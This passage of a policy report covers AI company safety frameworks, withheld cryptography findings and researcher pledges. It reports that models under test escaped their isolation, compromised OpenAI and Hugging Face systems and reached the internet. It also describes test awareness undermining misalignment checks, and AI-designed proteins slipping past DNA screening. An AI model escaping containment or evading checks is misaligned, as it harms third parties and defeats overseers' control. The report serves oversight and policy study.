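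Outsiders can check very little when findings are withheld. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, notes that neither the companies nor the federal government has said which standards are affected, or whether the findings break them or only weaken the assumptions behind them. The public also cannot tell whether the two companies found the same weakness, or how long either waited before reporting it.

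Cryptographers normally have ways to settle such questions. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a Cryptography Engineering blog post by the cryptographer Matthew Green, explains that anyone can verify a complete attack by running the code and seeing whether it recovers keys. For a subtler result, a computer can check a formal proof, but experts still have to confirm that the proof is of the right statement. Independent cryptographers examined Anthropic's post-quantum attack after it was published and concluded that it was not practical, but they cannot examine the withheld findings.

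The companies could let others check some of their claims later without revealing the method now. Each could publish a digital fingerprint of its research records, a short code that discloses nothing about the contents but would later prove that nobody had altered them since. This would discourage either company from changing its story, though it would not show that the findings are correct.

### Power, hidden errors and rediscovery

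Withholding a finding can concentrate power among those who know it. The Rupture Brief objects that two companies and the officials they consult are becoming the only ones who know where online encryption is weak. Early access to models raises the same problem, because a developer can favour friendly researchers and shut out critics.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report by Stanford researchers, suggests a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access. Auditors could then publish unflattering results without fear of losing access. A board would clearly be better than letting the developer choose, but somebody would have to appoint its members, and the members would join the small group with privileged knowledge. For the cryptography findings, including independent cryptographers from several countries would make power less concentrated but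 increase the risk of leaks.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, attributes much of modern cryptography's strength to decades of open research and independent peer review. Goldwasser also supports responsible disclosure when defenders need time, and distinguishes caution about publishing discoveries from slowing discovery. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products and would benefit from more investment in cryptography, but the distinction is sound. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the article to defend doing the research. The argument for peer review applies to them too, and they could partly address it by letting outside experts examine the findings in confidence.

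The most practical objection to withholding research is that it rarely stays secret for long. Other groups replicated GPT-2 within months, and Anthropic and OpenAI warn that "American labs are not the only research labs". Shevlane and Dafoe reply that defenders should consider all potential attackers, not just the most capable. Many criminals could exploit a weakness only after someone had published the method, even if a hostile state may rediscover it independently.

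Even a short-lived secret can help if defenders use the time. Suppose organisations replace the weak cryptography at a steady rate over *M* months, and attackers rediscover the weakness after *t* months, before the work is complete. The share of systems still exposed is then

1 − *t*/*M*.

If replacement takes 48 months and rediscovery takes 12, attackers will find 75% of systems exposed. Keeping the secret for 24 months lowers that to 50%, as does finishing the replacement in 24 months if rediscovery still takes 12. But if a vague warning leads organisations to take 96 months instead of 48, 75% of systems will still be exposed after 24 months, and the extra year of secrecy will have gained nothing. Naming the affected algorithms while withholding the method would help organisations decide what to replace first, but it would also help attackers decide where to look.

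## Safety frameworks in AI companies and how well they have been kept

A company that decides case by case whether to release a dangerous model can nearly always find a reason to release it. The leading AI companies have therefore published safety frameworks, in which they settle part of the decision before anyone knows how much they would lose by delaying.

### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a conditional promise by an AI company. The company names a capability that would make a model dangerous, such as the ability to help a novice build a biological weapon. It says how it will test for that capability and which safeguards it will have in place once a model has that capability. It also names the people who will decide whether the tests and safeguards are good enough.

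Governments encouraged companies to adopt safety frameworks. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* advised companies to tie specific safeguards to each risk threshold and to be ready to pause if those safeguards were missing. In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.

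OpenAI (2025) pointed out in a progress report before the Paris summit that it already had a framework from December 2023. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft, largely made up of placeholders, and published a fuller version six months late, according to Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the Midas Project's record of how AI companies change or break their safety policies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found capability thresholds in nine, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

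Researchers first have to write a testable threshold. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one threshold concerns AI that automates AI research. Anthropic would consider it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed and automation plausibly explained much of the increase. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, and doubling the speed of progress would make it 81-fold. Researchers would also have to judge how much of the gain came from automation rather than extra staff or computing power. Anthropic reworded this threshold in April and again in July 2026, and concedes that it has "proven difficult to operationalize".

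Good testers try to show that their employer's product is dangerous. METR lists "full capability elicitation" among the common elements of safety frameworks, meaning that testers push a model hard enough to avoid underestimating its abilities. Testers also need time, and in 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six because the shorter interval had led teams to sacrifice quality for frequency. It also removed a fixed safety margin below its thresholds, arguing that nobody could yet say how wide the margin should be. Both changes were reasonable, but they gave the company more latitude.

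The researchers then write up their findings for decision-makers. At OpenAI, they produce one report on what a model can do and another on how well the safeguards work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Anthropic publishes a combined report every three to six months. The report must include an estimate of the risk that remains after safeguards, an explanation of why the benefits justify that risk, and a review of earlier decisions to release models inside the company.

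Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) defends eight claims about misalignment, the danger that models might pursue goals their developers did not intend. One claim is that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped the staff's notice. The report supports this with four lines of evidence and rates each as showing, at most, that such misalignment is "unlikely".

Several pieces of weak evidence can support a strong conclusion if they are independent. If four independent checks each had a 30% chance of missing a problem, all four would miss it less than 1% of the time. But a single cause might defeat all four, such as a model behaving well whenever it recognises a test, and the chance of them all missing the problem could then be as high as 30%. Anthropic lists this kind of test awareness among the report's limitations.

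### Who can stop a release

The companies differ in who makes the final decision. The table's entries for Anthropic come from version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 2026, and those for OpenAI come from its *Preparedness Framework*. The entries for Google DeepMind come from *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of the companies' 2025 policies.

| Company | Who can stop a release | Who oversees the decision | Who may change the rules |
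|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The chief executive and the officer propose changes; the board approves them after consulting the Trust |
| OpenAI | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | The board's Safety and Security Committee, which can also delay a release | Company leaders, after the advisory group has reviewed the proposal |
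| Google DeepMind | Internal councils, which approve a plan once a model reaches an alert threshold | Google's own governance bodies | Google, which published three versions between May 2024 and September 2025 |

At both Anthropic and OpenAI, executives responsible for revenue can approve a release, and OpenAI's leaders can reject their advisory group's recommendation. Since April 2025, OpenAI has also reserved the right to lower its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI announces the change.

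If Anthropic's executives want to go ahead with a model largely because rivals' models already pose similar dangers, they need explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. This makes it harder for the company to excuse a series of releases on the grounds that each adds little risk.

Anthropic's other outside checks are limited in scope. The company must commission an external review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a model crosses the automated-research threshold and the public report omits so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions. Another firm reviews Anthropic about once a year, but checks only whether the company followed its procedures. Staff may be a better check, since at least 200 of them receive the complete report and can object if the public version is misleading.

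California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Gallagher points out that Anthropic wrote a separate, less detailed document to comply, which sets out tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The company can therefore rewrite its main policy without breaking the law. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size.

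### The 2023 promises to the White House

The most systematic study of whether AI companies keep their promises covers an older set, the eight voluntary commitments that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on phrases from the commitments.

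| Commitment | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Attack one's own models to find dangers (red-teaming) | 3 |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 4 |
| Protect unreleased model weights | 3 |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 2 |
| Help people recognise AI-generated content | 4 |
| Report capabilities, limitations and safety tests | 7 |
| Do research on risks to society | 4 |
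| Use AI on major social problems and educate the public | 3 |

The researchers searched the companies' own publications up to 31 December 2024 and ignored leaks and press reports. They gave a company a point when its documents provided enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described. They scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, making 480 judgements in total.

Scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI, with a mean of 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Companies that had signed earlier also tended to score higher.

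The 16 companies did worst on protecting model weights, with a mean score of 17%, or about eight of 48 possible points across three indicators. Eleven of them, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

A company with a low score may still have kept its commitments, because Wang and colleagues scored public disclosure, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company may have excellent security for its model weights but not disclose it, to avoid helping thieves. Some signatories hardly develop models at all, so the commitment to protect weights barely applied to them. A high score shows that a company documented a practice, but not how well it carried the practice out or whether it would have done the same without the commitments.

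The study therefore reveals more about the design of the commitments than about the companies' honesty. Nobody had set up a way to monitor the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend precise wording, different promises for different kinds of company, and a public report on what each signatory has done, for example six months after signing. Safety frameworks are more specific than the 2023 commitments, so outsiders can more easily tell when a company departs from its framework.

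### Rules that gave way in 2026

Anthropic's original framework, from September 2023, committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, which Gallagher calls the strongest safety commitment of any frontier developer. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the framework set out the protections needed at each capability level to keep risk acceptable. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a version that no longer contains the commitment to pause (Anthropic 2026). The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own.

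Anthropic's main argument is that society's risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this situation "has not yet arisen". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member also preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

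Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a different reason. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. The pressure is still a serious objection to strict rules, because a rule that depends on honest tests can make those tests less honest. But any threshold with real consequences creates such pressure, and removing the consequences reduces it by making the test results matter less.

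Some conditional promises remain. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures, it will match them or wait until it can. Neither promise covers a close race against a competitor with weak safety measures, which is when a promise would matter most. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in that case.

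In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now see no value in any laboratory's promises. "Withdrew" is more accurate than "broke", since Anthropic had always said it would revise the policy and published its reasons for this revision, but the difference is small for anyone who had relied on the promise. Anthropic had also loosened its rules in May 2025. Eight days before it activated a stricter set of protections, it decided that their security requirements need not cover sophisticated insiders.

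Anthropic has replaced some firm commitments with public goals, and it reports its progress on them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company met a goal for testing its defences against misuse, almost three months early. The goal was to build a system at least as good at finding ways round its safeguards against biological weapons as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, who are rewarded for finding them. Public goals can evidently produce results, though Anthropic both set this one and judged whether it had been met.

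OpenAI left its rule in place but disputed what it required. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it rated High for cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that the Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misalignment for a model with this rating. OpenAI acknowledged deep in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It said that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently over long periods. It added that it had no robust way to test for that ability. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

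OpenAI's reading is a poor safety rule even if it matches the wording, because a company that cannot test for a condition cannot know when it applies. OpenAI treated that uncertainty as a reason to go ahead. No independent body could settle the dispute before the release.

Gallagher found similar problems elsewhere:

- Google released an updated version of its "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. A spokesperson first said that the tests of the older model still applied, then that Google had done additional ones.
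- xAI had promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a particular test. A week later it released one that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit did not apply to a model for writing code.

These accounts come from a critic, but each includes the company's explanation. In each case, the company decided on its own that its rule did not prevent it from going ahead.

### Models that left their test environments

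The rules in dispute so far concerned releases, but in July 2026 models still under test caused harm. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts that, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, its models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a model-hosting company that nobody had instructed them to target.

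OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards so that testers could see their full abilities. This exposes a weakness in safety frameworks, because testing for a dangerous capability becomes more dangerous as it becomes more thorough. A company therefore has to have containment ready before testing shows whether the model requires it. Ortutay's timeline also lists intrusions by models from Anthropic, Google and Meta.

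OpenAI called the July incident a "warning shot" and brought in the security company CrowdStrike as an adviser. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published their own investigations. These details come from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the policy OpenAI later adopted.

A similar but smaller incident occurred on 20 September, when a model in training gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. Stopping the work took another two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause and added two independent barriers.

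OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes a system that divides a model's life into three stages. A model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards.

| Stage | How OpenAI uses the model | What it mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Trains and tests it in isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Lets staff use it for real work, with access to the internet, company messages and source code | The model's own training to behave as intended, filters and monitoring |
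| External deployment | Offers it to the public and to organisations | The same training, filters and investigations of misuse |

OpenAI now trains frontier models without an internet connection, because it does not yet trust a model's training to prevent harm during this stage. It has its strongest models continually try to break the containment so that staff can find the gaps. Before a model's first review, researchers test whether it evades security limits and whether its reasoning is open enough to monitor. They also replay records of past programming work at the company to see how the model would behave. Before the second review, they run a wider set of safety tests and re-examine any alerts from internal use. Outside organisations also test the most capable models.

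OpenAI can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That figure excludes the time people take to give the order, which may have caused most of the delay in September. A rule that automatically stops work when monitors detect that a model has reached the internet is more useful for that problem.

OpenAI wants safety cases to provide the evidence for continuing development. Under its September guidelines, a safety case for a training run should cover the technical safeguards, how staff operate them, and investigations of incidents in which models misbehaved. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged companies to produce and share safety cases, and governments to consider using them to check compliance with future rules. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, tie each case to a particular setting, so an argument for using a model inside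 a company would not justify releasing it to the public.

A simple threshold lets a company continue until a test shows danger, whereas a safety case requires it to stop unless it can show that continuing is safe. Requiring a safety case for GPT-5.3-Codex would have made the missing test for long-term independence a reason to wait.

The weakness is that the same company writes and accepts the safety case. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision at each stage and a board committee oversees the process, but no external reviewer has the power to refuse approval. *Safety cases for frontier AI* recommends developing third-party reviewers, which would help if companies could not pick the reviewers most likely to agree with them.

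### Pauses and a shelved release

Companies also held back several times in 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that on 7 August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its next model, Astra, had critical cyber capabilities, and slowed work on it. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, OpenAI named Astra and the Hugging Face incident as signs of growing risk. The company had stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. Heath (2026) adds in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI moved resources to safety.

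OpenAI gave Astra its first Critical rating in *Path to Astra* on 1 September. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release for models rated High, and also during development for those rated Critical.

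The best evidence that a framework can work is that OpenAI slowed down in response to preliminary evidence, gathered more, and then applied its most demanding category to its own product. Outside testing later supported the rating. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that both models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run.

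The pause from 20 September to 1 October is a more mixed case. Monitoring worked and the company made a real sacrifice, but containment had failed for the second time in three months. Pausing is a good response to a failure, but it is weaker evidence of whether a company will hold back before one happens.

OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra before any public harm occurred. *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* (Smith, 2026) reported the decision on 29 September. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026), the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI had planned to release it in October, so the tests stopped a nearly finished product. The loss was limited because GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

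At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models to let safety and security keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Nine months earlier, it had declined to guarantee such a pause. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay that also proposed principles for legislation (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei, 2026). Pausing general release does not by itself stop training or internal use, and the pause is too recent to show how long Anthropic will keep to it if rivals continue.

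These cases differ from the rules that companies did not keep mostly in who controlled the delay. Companies seem willing to pause but reluctant to let a rule decide for them. OpenAI held back when its own tests or systems had shown a specific problem, and it could decide when to resume. Neither of its training pauses lasted longer than two weeks. Anthropic's old promise could have stopped the company for as long as its safeguards fell short, whatever its rivals did, and the company dropped the promise before having to act on it.

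Their restraint was not entirely voluntary either. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June the government had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and wanted to approve access customer by customer. After that request and the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had good reason to expect closer scrutiny of Astra. It is impossible to tell how much of its caution came from the framework and how much from the prospect of intervention.

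The number of paused releases does not measure how often safety frameworks work, because companies announce the releases they stop, but outsiders seldom hear about doubts that staff raised before a release went ahead. OpenAI could make its record easier to judge by publishing what the Safety Advisory Group recommended for each major model and whether the company's leaders followed the advice. It could do this without revealing sensitive technical details.

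## Public pledges by groups of researchers

Companies wrote their own safety frameworks and have been free to rewrite them. Researchers can also make promises as a group, across many employers, and no single company can withdraw those. Their public pledges fall into three types:

- statements of values, which set out what the signers think the field should aim for
- conduct pledges, in which the signers promise to do or avoid particular things themselves
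- petitions, which ask a government or somebody else to act

Only a conduct pledge gives the signers something specific that they could be caught breaking.

### The Asilomar AI Principles

The best-known statement of values in AI, the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), came from a conference of more than 100 researchers and other prominent people at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. It has 23 principles. Under Principle 5, teams should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety. Under Principle 9, the designers and builders of advanced AI have a share of the moral responsibility for how people use it. Under Principle 22, AI systems that improve or copy themselves should be under strict control.

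According to *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*, 1,797 AI and robotics researchers signed the Asilomar AI Principles, along with 3,923 other people, so fewer than a third of the signatures came from the field. Elon Musk was one of the other signers. Principle 5 calls for avoiding corner-cutting on safety standards but doesn't specify any standard, so it can't be used to determine whether Musk's company xAI cut corners when it released a coding model that exceeded the company's own limit on lying.

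Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, objected that the two Asilomar principles on transparency cover only the causes of harm and the use of AI in court decisions. The objection seems fair, since the public might also want to know what a company is building and why. But a stricter principle would probably have attracted fewer signatures, and every pledge involves this tradeoff.

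### What a pledge can do without enforcement

Usually nobody checks whether signers keep a pledge. A pledge can still influence them by showing that others share their belief, since people often don't act on a belief they think few others hold. In the survey by Abdalla's team, computer science students underestimated how widely others shared their ethical concerns.

A public list of names creates common knowledge, meaning each signer knows what the others think and knows that they know it too. Google and OpenAI employees had this in mind when they published a letter on military AI during a dispute with the US Department of War. They believed officials were playing their employers off against each other, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand", as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*.

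Suppose 100 laboratory heads would each switch to a safer, slightly more expensive supplier if they expected at least half of the others to do so. If each guesses that only 20 others would, nobody switches. A public pledge with 60 names shows them that the guess was too low, and all 100 can switch without anyone changing their values. But if each would switch only when every other laboratory did, 60 names would not be enough. Pledges therefore work best where people are willing to act before everyone has joined.

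A pledge also helps people who want to object. A doctoral student can more easily challenge the use of a careless supplier if the supervisor has publicly promised not to use one. Signers who break a promise may lose their colleagues' respect if the promise is clear enough for colleagues to recognise the breach.

### The protein designers' ten commitments

Protein designers use AI to create proteins that do not exist in nature, some of which could become vaccines or medicines. Someone could misuse the same software to design a toxin. In October 2023, the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington held a summit on these risks, modelled on the 1975 Asilomar meeting about genetic engineering. The discussions led to a pledge, *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024).

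More than 100 senior scientists from over 20 countries initially signed the pledge, according to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*. By April 2025 it had 186 signers, including two Nobel laureates in chemistry, David Baker and Frances Arnold, as well as the geneticist George Church and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz. Only researchers who develop the technology can sign, but anyone can join a separate list of supporters. GeekWire (2024) noted that nobody from Google DeepMind, which built the protein-folding program AlphaFold, was among the early signers. Two people from the company were on the list a year later. Signing does not commit a researcher's employer.

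The last column of the table is an assessment of how easily an outsider could tell whether a signer had kept each commitment.

| Commitment | One suggested way to carry it out | Could an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Do research that benefits society, and avoid work likely to cause overall harm or enable misuse | Work with funders and governments on research goals | Hardly, since signers judge what is likely |
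| 2. Support preparation for disease outbreaks and other emergencies | Join a scientific response team | Partly |
| 3. Buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders | Share a list of such suppliers | Yes, from purchase records |
| 4. Help to improve screening | Build AI tools that detect hazardous sequences | Yes, if the work is public |
| 5. Keep evaluating one's own software, and reduce meaningful risks | Test a model before release, and limit access if a risk remains | Partly, if the tests are public |
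| 6. Help to improve methods of evaluation | Develop shared tests | Yes, if the work is public |
| 7. Review the field's capabilities and risks at regular, secure meetings | Invite regulators as well as scientists | Only whether the meetings take place |
| 8. Report concerning research | Tell the appropriate authorities | Hardly, since most reports are confidential |
| 9. Communicate the benefits and risks of one's research | Describe both when releasing software | Yes |
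| 10. Revise the commitments and share them with newcomers | Discuss them with students | Partly |

The suggestions are optional, and signers may carry out each commitment as they see fit. Under Commitment 5, they also make the most important judgement themselves, deciding whether a risk is "meaningful" enough to delay or restrict a release. A cautious reviewer and an enthusiastic one could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same model and both claim to have kept the pledge. The signers believe that the benefits of sharing methods openly strongly outweigh the risks, and they warn against exaggerating dangers to justify secrecy.

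### DNA synthesis as a checkpoint

Commitment 3 is much more precise. It relies on the fact that a protein designed on a computer cannot hurt anyone until somebody makes it. The software produces a sequence of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. A laboratory then typically works out a stretch of DNA that encodes the sequence, orders that DNA from a specialist company and puts it into cells, which make the protein. The company sees the order before making the DNA, so it can first compare the sequence with those of known toxins and pathogens and check who the customer is.

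Baker and Church also want suppliers to log every order. The Institute for Protein Design's *David Baker and George Church call for enhanced controls on DNA synthesis* (2024) explains that investigators could decrypt the records if a new biological threat appeared. A log would help trace an attack that screening had missed, and the prospect of being traced might deter some attackers.

Screening can miss a protein that AI has redesigned so that its sequence looks unfamiliar. Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, describe research in which AI-designed variants got past screening software. The researchers also showed that the software could be patched, and the variants they tested in a laboratory were not active enough to work. Two signers, Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann, have worked on the problem with a representative of the DNA suppliers' consortium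 and others in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues). Commitment 4 calls for this kind of work, though they might have done it without the pledge.

The larger gap is that an attacker will not sign the pledge and can look for a supplier that does not screen. Closing it requires rules for suppliers. A group of suppliers set up voluntary screening in 2009, and executive orders from Presidents Biden and Trump tied federal funding to the use of suppliers that screen, according to Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*. In June 2026, scientists, technologists and security experts petitioned Congress to make screening and record-keeping compulsory, in a text reprinted in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). They want the law to cover machines that make DNA as well as companies that sell it. The protein designers'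 pledge can help prepare for such a law by showing that many customers already accept screening.

### The 2025 workshop and the missing compliance record

In January 2025, protein designers and biosecurity experts met in Washington at the Responsible Biodesign Workshop to put the commitments into practice. The workshop's report, *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*, recommends work in three areas: screening that can handle AI-designed sequences, assessment of the risks and benefits of design tools, and regular contact between scientists and policy specialists. In a concrete step towards commitment 10, a fellow at Rosetta Commons, the protein-modelling network that co-hosted the workshop, helped write a biosecurity module for protein design courses at Johns Hopkins University. Rosetta Commons (2025) describes both the workshop and the module.

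Commitment 5 mainly covers software that already exists, but Hanke and colleagues quote a recommendation from the same initiative to develop reviews for use both before and after a model is built. They argue that early review suits biology because developers often know from the start what a model is for. EVEScape, for example, was designed to predict which mutations would help a virus escape the immune system, so its developers could see the potential for misuse before testing it. Hanke and colleagues propose starting a review if a team expects its model to have a dangerous capability or plans to train it on sensitive pathogen data.

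No one appears to have published a measure of how many signers keep the commitments. The organisers told GeekWire that they did not intend to enforce them. Ian Haydon, one of the drafters, called implementation "the next and most important step" and expected researchers to work closely with funders, publishers and policymakers.

The available figures don't show the effect of signing. Hanke and colleagues cite a report on more than 1,100 biological AI models, which found that fewer than 1.5% had any safeguard against misuse. But the report covered the whole field, not just signers' models, and most biological models pose no substantial risk and may not need safeguards. The *Biosecurity Statements Repository* records what some developers have done. For AlphaFold 3, it lists expert advice, tests for misuse risk and community consultations. But DeepMind and a sister company developed AlphaFold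 3, so the entry is better evidence of company practice than of the effect of signing.

Commitment 3 would be the easiest to measure. The organisers could ask all 186 signers each year which DNA suppliers they used, then publish the results and the number who did not answer. To find out whether the pledge made a difference, they would also need to ask researchers who had not signed, since funding rules may already require both groups to use suppliers that screen.

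### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of competing AI companies published a petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The version with 1,171 signatures lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. The count had risen to 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026).

The signers warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They say society might need more time, but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

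The petition does not ask any company to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that, according to experts, companies want a neutral body to verify a slowdown and apply the same rules to everyone at once. Without that, a company that slowed down could not be sure that its rivals had too. The petition appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

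Signers disagree about who should start. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would "like to see labs start designing these mechanisms voluntarily", before the government gets involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, supports asking the government for something "that is not possible for the labs to do on their own".

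Schulman's position is compatible with the others, because designing a mechanism is a much smaller step for a company than stopping work. Companies could agree now on what to measure and how to check it, even if none of them would slow down first. Antitrust law may limit how far they can go, though, because it restricts agreements between rivals. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a third OpenAI signer, Geoff Penington, who expects antitrust problems. The legal risk is a good reason to involve the government early.

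### What the signatures prove

Mowshowitz reproduces a rough count of signers by company from the day the petition came out. The staff numbers come from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signers | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

These figures do not show what most employees think. Some of the other 96% may disagree, but others may not have heard of the petition in time or may avoid public statements. The names are more informative than the share, because many signers run the research they say could get out of control.

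A signature is also stronger evidence of commitment when the signer takes a risk by signing. When Google employees signed the letter against Project Maven, they were opposing their employer. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape its wording. Staff at both companies probably risked little by signing. Meta declined to comment, according to ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), so its employees may have taken a greater risk.

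Signers would also not necessarily accept a slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of the signers he had spoken to "don't want a pause". Mowshowitz thinks the wording is deliberately ambiguous so that people with different views could sign, and defends this as necessary for broad support. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, welcomed the petition but called it "a far cry from real candor". He would have preferred that it explicitly mention an option to stop. Mowshowitz agreed on the substance but thought the word "stop" would have put off many signers.

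### Sincerity, self-interest and China

Other critics questioned why the signers needed Washington. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) quotes the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky, who described the petition as asking the government to "stop the very work I am doing". The signers reply that if one company held back, its rivals would remain free to continue. That explains why they did not stop, but not why they proposed so little. As the newsletter points out, founders and chief scientists could have suggested a date or draft criteria for slowing down. Amodei did publish a three-part plan in September.

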